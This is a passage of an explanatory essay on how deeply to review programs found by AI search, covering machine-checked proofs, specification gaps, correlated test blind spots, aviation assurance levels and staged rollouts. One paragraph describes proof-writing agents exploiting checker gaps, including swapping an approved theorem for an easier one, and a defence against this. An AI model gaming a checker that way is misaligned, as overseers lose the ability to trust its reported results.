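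Policies are harder to verify because each action affects what happens next. VIPER, a 2018 method, trains decision trees to imitate neural networks. Each branch of a decision tree ends in one action, so a solver can work out what would follow from that action in the situations that lead to it. The VIPER paper used this approach to prove that a tree would never lose a simplified version of the video game Pong. Such a proof relies on equations for how the game or machine behaves. If a robot's motors respond more slowly than the equations assume, the proof may not apply to that robot.

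### Proofs of large programs in 2026

Until recently, proving anything substantial about a large program took years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs took about 3 person-years for the CompCert compiler and 20 for seL4, a small operating system kernel. Experts wrote these proofs in languages such as Rocq and Isabelle, whose checkers verify every logical step.

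AI agents can now write most of a proof like this. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that this costs a few dollars per line of code, although the amount varies a lot between algorithms and models. At that price, proving a property of a 25-line program like c12 could cost less than the $800 to $1,400 estimated for a FunSearch experiment. Someone would still have to decide which property to prove.

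In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise specifications, then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs.

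The work also uncovered bugs that had escaped testing for years. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, takes an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer is unlikely to try such an input, but a proof has to cover every input in its range. The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux. They also cover only the stated properties, so an image decoder proved never to crash could still turn every picture black.

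The following month, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) announced proofs about libsignal, the code library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind's agents proved that the compiled code protects messages in several ways, including protection after an attacker has temporarily gained access to a device. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the whole process took four weeks.

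These proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines specify what security means and describe how the processor executes each instruction. They are only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but they would still fill about 260 code reviews of 100 lines each. Google considers 100 lines a reasonable size for a review. Human experts reviewed every specification.

The result is also narrower than a proof that Signal is secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of libsignal. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that they assumed, rather than proved, that the basic cryptographic components were sound. The proofs would also probably not reveal code added to the app to copy messages before they are encrypted.

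### Reviewing the specification

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that having AI prove its code correct would be better than having people review it. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker will reject it, and the checker is small enough for experts to examine closely. It can still have bugs, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the proof checker Lean has had some. But developers have written several independent versions of Lean's core, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

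With a reliable checker, nobody needs to read 6.5 million lines of Lean, or to search the code for faults that the proof rules out. But someone still has to decide whether the proved statement is the one that matters. The AlphaProof Code team put most of its effort into specifications, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the team's conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

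A correct specification can still leave out the purpose of the program. *signal shot pre launch* describes how an AI model translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file recovers the original for any input under about a gigabyte. This property is important, but a program that stored every file uncompressed would also satisfy it.

One way to find gaps in a specification is to look for a useless program that meets it. Suppose a specification requires a packing rule to finish, use memory safely, put each item in exactly one bin and never overfill a bin. A rule that gives each item its own bin meets all four requirements. With sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100, it uses about 2.5 times as many bins as the items' total size requires. The specification therefore needs a statement about the number of bins, or engineers have to measure that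 number separately.

Planting faults in a program can also test its specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues put two old bugs back into Signal's code, and their system proved each faulty version insecure. If it had proved either one secure, the specification would have been missing something. Reviewers should also check that a theorem's assumptions can all be true at once. A theorem about items that are both smaller than 20 and larger than 100 holds for every packing rule, because no such items exist.

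Agents that write proofs can also exploit gaps, because they search for anything the checker will accept. An agent that can edit the theorem may replace it with one that is easier to prove. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about machine-written proofs, recommends keeping the approved theorem statements in a separate directory and using tools to confirm that the finished proofs match them. Its author also runs a registry where human experts can approve the statements.

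The proved statement must also describe the software that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a reply. Its design exists as a paper, Lean statements and working code, and the developers don't promise that the three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements to find out. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for Signal, avoid much of this problem because they apply to the instructions the processor executes.

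Some claims about a program can't be proved from its code at all, as c12 shows.

| Claim about c12 | What could establish it |
|---|---|
| It finishes and uses memory safely | A restricted language such as Anvil |
| A particular packing is valid | A check of that packing |
| It never leaves 8 to 21 units free, for whole-number sizes from 20 to 100 | Trying all 7,371 combinations |
| It never uses more than a stated multiple of the optimal number of bins | A mathematical proof |
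| It uses fewer bins than Best Fit in a particular warehouse | Measurements on that warehouse's items |

The fourth claim is easy to prove if the multiple is large enough. With sizes from 20 to 100, every bin c12 uses holds at least 20 units, and no packing can put more than 150 in a bin. c12 therefore never uses more than 7.5 times the optimal number of bins. The worst case is at least 2.17 times the optimal number, as the list of small and large items showed. A limit of 7.5 is too loose to give useful assurance about the cost of bins, though a longer proof could narrow the range.

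The last claim depends on the warehouse as well as the code. A mathematician might prove that c12 beats Best Fit on average when sizes are independent and evenly spread from 20 to 100. To use that theorem, the warehouse would still need data showing that its item sizes meet those conditions.

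## Choosing the depth of review

No single check detects every way in which a program found by search can fail.

| Failure | Held-out evaluation | Adversarial testing | Reading the code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky score | Detects it well | Little help | Little help | Seldom possible |
| Evaluator exploitation | Only if the new tests close the gap | Sometimes | Often, if the code is short | Only if the specification rules out the shortcut |
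| Distribution shift | Only with data from the new conditions | Shows which changes do harm | Can reveal what the program assumes | Covers the stated range and nothing outside it |
| Rare bad input | Usually misses it | Detects it best | Sometimes, if the reader can predict the program | Rules it out for the proved property |
| Unsafe execution | Only if a test triggers it | Often, by fuzzing | Often, if the code is short | Rules it out |
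| Wrong objective | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes, if the reader knows the task | Misses it |

A program has the wrong objective when its score accurately measures something other than what its users need. FunSearch counted the bins that c12 used, but a warehouse may have floor space for only ten open bins at a time. Any test that only counts bins will miss this problem. Someone who knows the warehouse might spot it while reading c12, but otherwise people would discover it only after they started using the program.

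### When checks share blind spots

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faulty programs. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faulty programs pass all three. Now suppose that 5% of faulty programs have a fault that none of the checks can detect, perhaps because all three rely on the same incomplete specification. Each check can still miss 10% overall, but about 5% of faulty programs pass all three, which is 50 times as many. If a program had a 30% chance of being faulty before the checks, passing all three lowers that chance to 0.04% in the first case but only to 2.1% in the second.

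Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give a general formula. Let a be the chance that one check misses a particular fault, and b the chance that another check misses it. Both vary from fault to fault. For a randomly chosen fault,

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + Cov(a, b).

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the faults that are hard for one check to find also tend to be hard for the other. Multiplying the two miss rates then underestimates how often both checks miss a fault. If each check is good at finding what the other misses, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer faults than the product of the two rates would predict.

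The researchers applied the formula to an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. In it, 27 students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. The average reader missed 42.6% of the faults and the average tester 48.3%.

| Two checks | Faults both would miss if misses were independent | Faults both would miss, estimated from the experiment |
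|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Adding a tester to a reader helps more than adding a second reader, even though readers found more faults on average. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another by 78% of the readers but only 19% of the testers. A reader and a tester together did better than two readers or two testers on both programs, though on one program they did slightly worse than they would have if their misses were independent. Sixteen faults are too few to give reliable percentages for other software.

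Tests written by a language model can share blind spots with the code they check. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for programming tasks on which models had produced faulty code. Tests written without the code found 25% of the faults, but tests written after the code found only about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The researchers had left out the easiest faults, so both rates would probably be higher on ordinary code.

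Taking a majority vote among programs that several models wrote for the same task also gives less protection than it seems to. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

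An engineer who has run one kind of check should usually spend any remaining review time on a different kind. If a language model writes the tests, it should write them from a description of the task before it sees the program. Preferably, someone other than the evaluator's author should write the held-out tests, because the same person may forget the same requirement in both.

### The case for going by size

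People can check short programs thoroughly and long ones only in part, so size is a natural way to choose the depth of review.

A reviewer should read all of a short rule (up to about 100 lines, in line with Google's guidance) and predict its decisions on new inputs before running it. If the predictions keep failing, as they would for c14, the reviewer should treat the program as tightly coupled even though it is short.

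For a longer program with separate modules, the reviewer can concentrate on the interfaces, the stored state and the riskiest code. The interfaces show what each module receives and returns, and the stored state shows how earlier events can affect later decisions. The riskiest code is the code that writes to memory, controls equipment or handles errors. Engineers should also test each module separately, because a separate test can directly call an unusual case that the whole program might reach only once in 10,000 runs.

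This approach fails when a program is very large or its parts all depend on one another, because a reader who checks a tenth of it learns little about the rest. Engineers then have to restrict what the code can do, check each answer, or contain the program by limiting what it can affect when it goes wrong. For example, they can run it with a time limit and no network access.

Reviewers can also ask for a simpler program. In the ten case studies by Cheng and colleagues, a search took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that is less than the cost of 20 minutes of reading. Another search may not find a program that is both simpler and as good, but at that price it is worth trying before anyone spends a day reading a complicated one.

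### The case for going by consequences

The main objection to basing the depth of review on a program's size is that size doesn't indicate how much damage the program can do. A three-line formula that sets the dose of a drug needs far more checking than a 3,000-line program that plays a video game.

Aviation regulators base the depth of review on the harm a software failure could cause. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration recognizes in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). It has five assurance levels, and a safety assessment of the whole system sets the minimum level for each piece of software according to how severe its failure would be. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author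 must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much less margin of safety, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
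| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by only 15%, but six times as many need an independent checker. When lives are at stake, the standard mostly adds independence, which makes sense because different checks can easily miss the same errors.

Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence at the highest level. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The standard therefore also requires evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked the software.

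One of its rules is that every line of code must trace back to a requirement. A program found by search would have difficulty meeting this rule, because a search produces lines without requirements, and someone would have to work them out afterwards. For the six middle rows of c12's table, a single requirement would be enough: never leave a gap of 8 to 21 units.

Outside aviation, it also matters how quickly people can notice a failure and undo it. The total loss is roughly the daily loss multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the failure. When c12 gives each of 500 boxes of size 68 its own bin, it wastes 250 bins, or $250 at a dollar each. A daily comparison with Best Fit would reveal the mistake that evening. With a drug overdose, people might notice within minutes and still be unable to undo it.

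### One rule for both

Engineers can combine the two approaches by using the consequences of failure to decide how much evidence a program needs, and its size and coupling to decide how to get that evidence. If no available method can provide enough evidence, they should simplify the program, restrict it or not use it.

| Worst plausible failure | Short and predictable program | Program with separate modules | Large or tightly coupled program |
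|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quickly undone | Read it and run held-out tests | Skim the interfaces and run held-out tests | Run held-out tests and contain it |
| Expensive, but possible to undo | Add predictions, adversarial tests and a staged rollout | Read the interfaces, state and riskiest parts; test each module; add adversarial tests and a staged rollout | Restrict it or check its answers; add adversarial tests and a staged rollout |
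| Severe or permanent | Add an independent review, and a proof of the critical properties where possible | Prove the critical properties of the riskiest modules, and have independent reviewers read the rest | Do not use it unless a proof or a check on every answer rules out the severe failure |

Choosing a row takes judgement, since people often underestimate what a program could do. It helps to ask what would happen if the program gave the worst output the surrounding system would accept. A scheduler that can only choose among suitable machines can do much less harm than one that can also shut machines down.

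### AlphaEvolve's data-center rule

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take another job even if most of its processors are free, so its remaining resources go unused. Novikov and colleagues treated the problem as online bin packing with two sizes per item, processing power and memory, and had AlphaEvolve improve the existing rule.

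The new rule is a single formula. For each machine, let x be the share of its free processing power that the job would use, and y the share of its free memory. The score is

−(x + y + y/x + x/y),

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they reach 2 only when x and y are equal. The formula therefore favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

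Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Free processors | Free memory | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 16 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |

The job goes to the second machine, even though it would have filled the first exactly. A reader can predict this surprising choice from the formula, but needs measurements to tell whether it suits Google's jobs.

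A reviewer can find a few other things in minutes by reading the code. The variables x and y are named "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but they are the shares that the job uses. If a job requests no processing power, x is zero and the formula divides by zero, so a reviewer should ask whether Borg ever passes it such a job. The formula also gives the same answer whether memory is in megabytes or gigabytes, unlike c12, whose decisions change with the units.

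AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. The researchers then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the rule already in production, so Google rolled it out to all its data centers, where measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in use for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve.

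Novikov and colleagues also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to do the ranking. They chose AlphaEvolve because its rule performed better and because engineers would find readable code easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Readable code does have those advantages when the formula is this short, but they would be much weaker for a rule like c14.

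A mistake in the rule could be expensive because it would affect every data center, but Google can undo it by going back to the old formula. Borg also limits the damage by applying the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job. The rule therefore belongs in the first column and second row of the table, which means reading every line, predicting the rule's choices, looking for bad inputs and rolling it out in stages. If we assume Google spends $1 billion a year on computing, a saving of 0.7% would be worth $7 million a year, which would easily pay for a more thorough review.

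### The Breakout policy

The Breakout policy in *Learning Beyond Gradients* is longer, but its parts have separate jobs:

- **Detectors** find the ball and the paddle, either from the game's 128 bytes of memory or from the colours on the screen.
- **Landing prediction** works out where the ball will reach the paddle's height, including bounces off the side walls.
- **Loop breaking** starts after 1,024 steps without a point. It shifts the paddle's aim by 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side, so that the ball leaves its repeating path.
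- **Late corrections** apply once the score reaches 432. They reduce the shift as the ball comes close and allow for the paddle's slight delay in responding.

The version that reads the game's memory scored the maximum of 864 in each of three episodes. Even if these episodes were independent and chosen at random, we could be 95% confident only that the policy falls short of 864 in fewer than 63% of episodes. The evidence may be weaker than that, because Codex had tuned the policy on the same game. The published command for repeating the result also fixes the random seed at 0, so the three episodes may be nearly identical.

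The three episodes leave several conditions untested. The paddle correction assumes a delay of one step, so it could be wrong in a game that sometimes repeats the previous action. Researchers often turn on these "sticky actions" to make Atari games less predictable, but Weng turned them off in a later experiment on 57 games. The episodes also don't test a different frame rate, a game that starts halfway through with unusual gaps in the wall, or, for the version that uses the screen, different colours.

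The screen version also shows that the modules are less separate than they look. Codex kept the controller and replaced the detectors that read memory with ones that read the screen. The score started at 310, rose to 428, and reached 864 only after Codex changed when one of the late corrections applies. A reviewer should therefore check how accurate the detectors need to be for the controller to work.

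Engineers can test each module separately. They can compare the detectors' output with the true positions in saved frames, and the predicted landing points with where the ball lands. They can test loop breaking by starting from a recording in which the ball is stuck. Then they can run the whole policy on a few hundred new seeds, with and without sticky actions.

This much review would be more than enough for a video game, and someone who only wants a high score could skip most of it. If engineers used the same design to control a robot arm, the arm could injure someone if the program missed an object. They would need to read every line of the code that limits the arm's movements and, if possible, prove that it enforces those limits.

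### A GPU kernel of 400 lines

The third program is an imagined 400-line kernel that multiplies matrices. Hundreds of threads run it at once, sharing memory and waiting for each other at certain points. If one line lets a thread continue too early, it can corrupt numbers that another part of the code is using, perhaps only for some matrix sizes or only on some runs. This makes the program tightly coupled. An error might be harmless in an experiment but could waste weeks of computing if the kernel is used to train a large model.

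The best first step is to ask whether the search needs to write the whole kernel. In another project, Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only the rule that an existing kernel uses to divide a large multiplication into blocks. The mathematical operation stayed the same, so a bad rule could make the kernel slow but not wrong, and a reviewer has much less to check than with 400 new lines. The researchers ran the search on half of the matrix shapes they had collected from users and held out the other half for testing. The resulting rule made the kernels 23% faster on average.

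If a new kernel is the only option, engineers can check its answers with little computation. To test whether C is the product of A and B, they pick a random list r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 20 such tests less than one time in a million. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the 20 tests take about 1.5% as much arithmetic as the multiplication. Real kernels round their results, so the test has to allow small differences and may miss small errors.

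Many kernels have no such shortcut and need differential testing, with awkward sizes, very large and very small numbers, and repeated runs. The tests should also use the chips the kernel will run on. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs AlphaEvolve's candidates directly on the graphics chips of its Frontier supercomputer and checks them against rules for numerical accuracy. A language model can save hardware time by first screening out kernels that look wrong, as in the system of Lange and colleagues.

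Complete review is possible even for code like this. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the central calculation in most language models, by 32%. It did so by editing compiler-generated code that wasn't designed for people to edit. The researchers compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Such a review makes sense for a kernel in a heavily used model, but few teams could do this for every kernel a search produces.

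### What these reviews might cost

No study has measured these reviews, so the estimates below rest on assumptions. They assume an engineer costs $100 an hour, an ordinary computer $1 an hour and a graphics chip $3 an hour.

| Program | Assumed reading time | Reading cost | Assumed tests | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center rule, one formula | 1 hour, including predictions | $100 | 1,000 replays of past workloads, 10 minutes each | about $170 |
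| Breakout policy, assumed 500 lines | 2.5 hours, at 200 lines an hour | $250 | 300 episodes of 20,000 steps, at 1,000 steps a second | less than $2 |
| GPU kernel, 400 lines | 8 hours, at 50 lines an hour | $800 | 10,000 quick comparisons and 1,000 slow runs with a tool that detects memory errors, about 3 hours in all | about $9 |

Even if the assumed speeds are wrong by a factor of three, running more tests on the policy and the kernel takes very little time compared with reading them, so it makes sense to test them first and read only those that pass. The data-center formula is so short that an engineer might as well read it before running any tests.

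The table leaves out the cost of building the tests, which can be much higher than either. Cheng and colleagues note that a cheap simulator that accurately represents a complex system is hard to build. Google already had one for its data centers, but a company without one might need months to build it. Such a company might do better with simpler tests and a slower rollout.

### Staged rollout

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe four steps for using AlphaEvolve: define the problem, measure candidates, optimize, and deploy the result directly into production. If a program's failure would be expensive, engineers should instead deploy it in a staged rollout, giving it a small share of the real work at first and increasing that share only if nothing goes wrong.

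The first stage can be a shadow run, in which the new program makes decisions that nobody carries out. Engineers compare these decisions with the old program's and look into the largest differences. This catches crashes, slow responses and strange choices at no risk. It can't show how the new program would handle the situations its own choices would have led to.

Next, the program takes over perhaps 1% of the work. Suppose a company schedules 10 million jobs a day and the new rule causes a failure once in 100,000 jobs. At 1%, the rule handles 100,000 jobs a day, so there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within three days. About three jobs would have failed by then, compared with 300 if the company had switched everything over. The stage should still last at least a week, because weekend work may differ from weekday work.

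Small stages are better at revealing harm than at measuring a small benefit. Suppose the share of stranded resources varies between clusters of machines with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.7 points, engineers would need roughly

2 × (2.8 × 2 / 0.7)² = 128

clusters with the new rule and another 128 with the old one. Comparing each cluster with its own past results can reduce this number. Engineers should switch whole clusters instead of some machines within each, since two rules that share a cluster would compete for the same jobs and affect each other's results.

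They should also decide in advance what will stop the rollout. Otherwise, people who have spent months on a program may explain away its first bad week.

### Falling back to the old rule

Each stage needs a fallback, usually the program that did the job before. Events such as a crash, a missed time limit, an invalid answer or an input outside the tested range should trigger it automatically. A gradual loss of performance is harder to tell from chance variation, so a person may need to decide whether to switch.

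The fallback must work when the new program has failed. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes how engineers avoided a circular dependency when they added a machine-learning model to Borg, Google's scheduler. Such models usually run on separate servers, but Borg would have had to schedule those servers, so a failure of the model could have stopped the scheduler needed to restart it. The engineers instead built the model into Borg's own program, so it also went through the scheduler's rigorous testing and rollout.

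How easily a program can be replaced depends on the state it leaves behind. Best Fit can replace c12 between any two items, because it only needs to know how full the bins are. A walking robot may fall if a new controller takes over mid-stride. If engineers have trained a model using a faulty kernel, switching kernels doesn't repair the model, so they also need a copy of the model saved before they started using that kernel.

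### When to review again

Approval applies to one version of a program, for one use, under the conditions tested. When a company modifies approved software, the FAA requires it to do a change impact analysis, identifying what changed, what the changes affect and which checks it must repeat. If someone changes one of c12's thresholds, engineers can limit the new review to the gaps on either side of that threshold and a fresh set of performance tests. A small change to c14 could affect almost any placement, so it would need a full review.

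A program can also need a new review when its code stays the same:

- The inputs move outside the tested range, or the new program no longer beats the old one.
- The surroundings change. A kernel may need new tests on a new chip, and c12 needs them if the bins change from 150 units to 300.
- Someone wants to use the program where a failure would do more harm. The FAA likewise does not accept software automatically at a higher level than the one it was developed for.
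- The program fails, or nearly does, in a way that the earlier checks should have caught.
- Someone finds a flaw in the evaluator.

A flaw in the evaluator can affect many programs at once. Before a company reuses approved software, the FAA expects it to review the software's service record and correct known deficiencies in the process that produced the software. For a program found by search, the evaluator is a central part of that process. If engineers discover that the evaluator never checked memory use, they need to recheck every program it helped select, including those that have caused no trouble so far.
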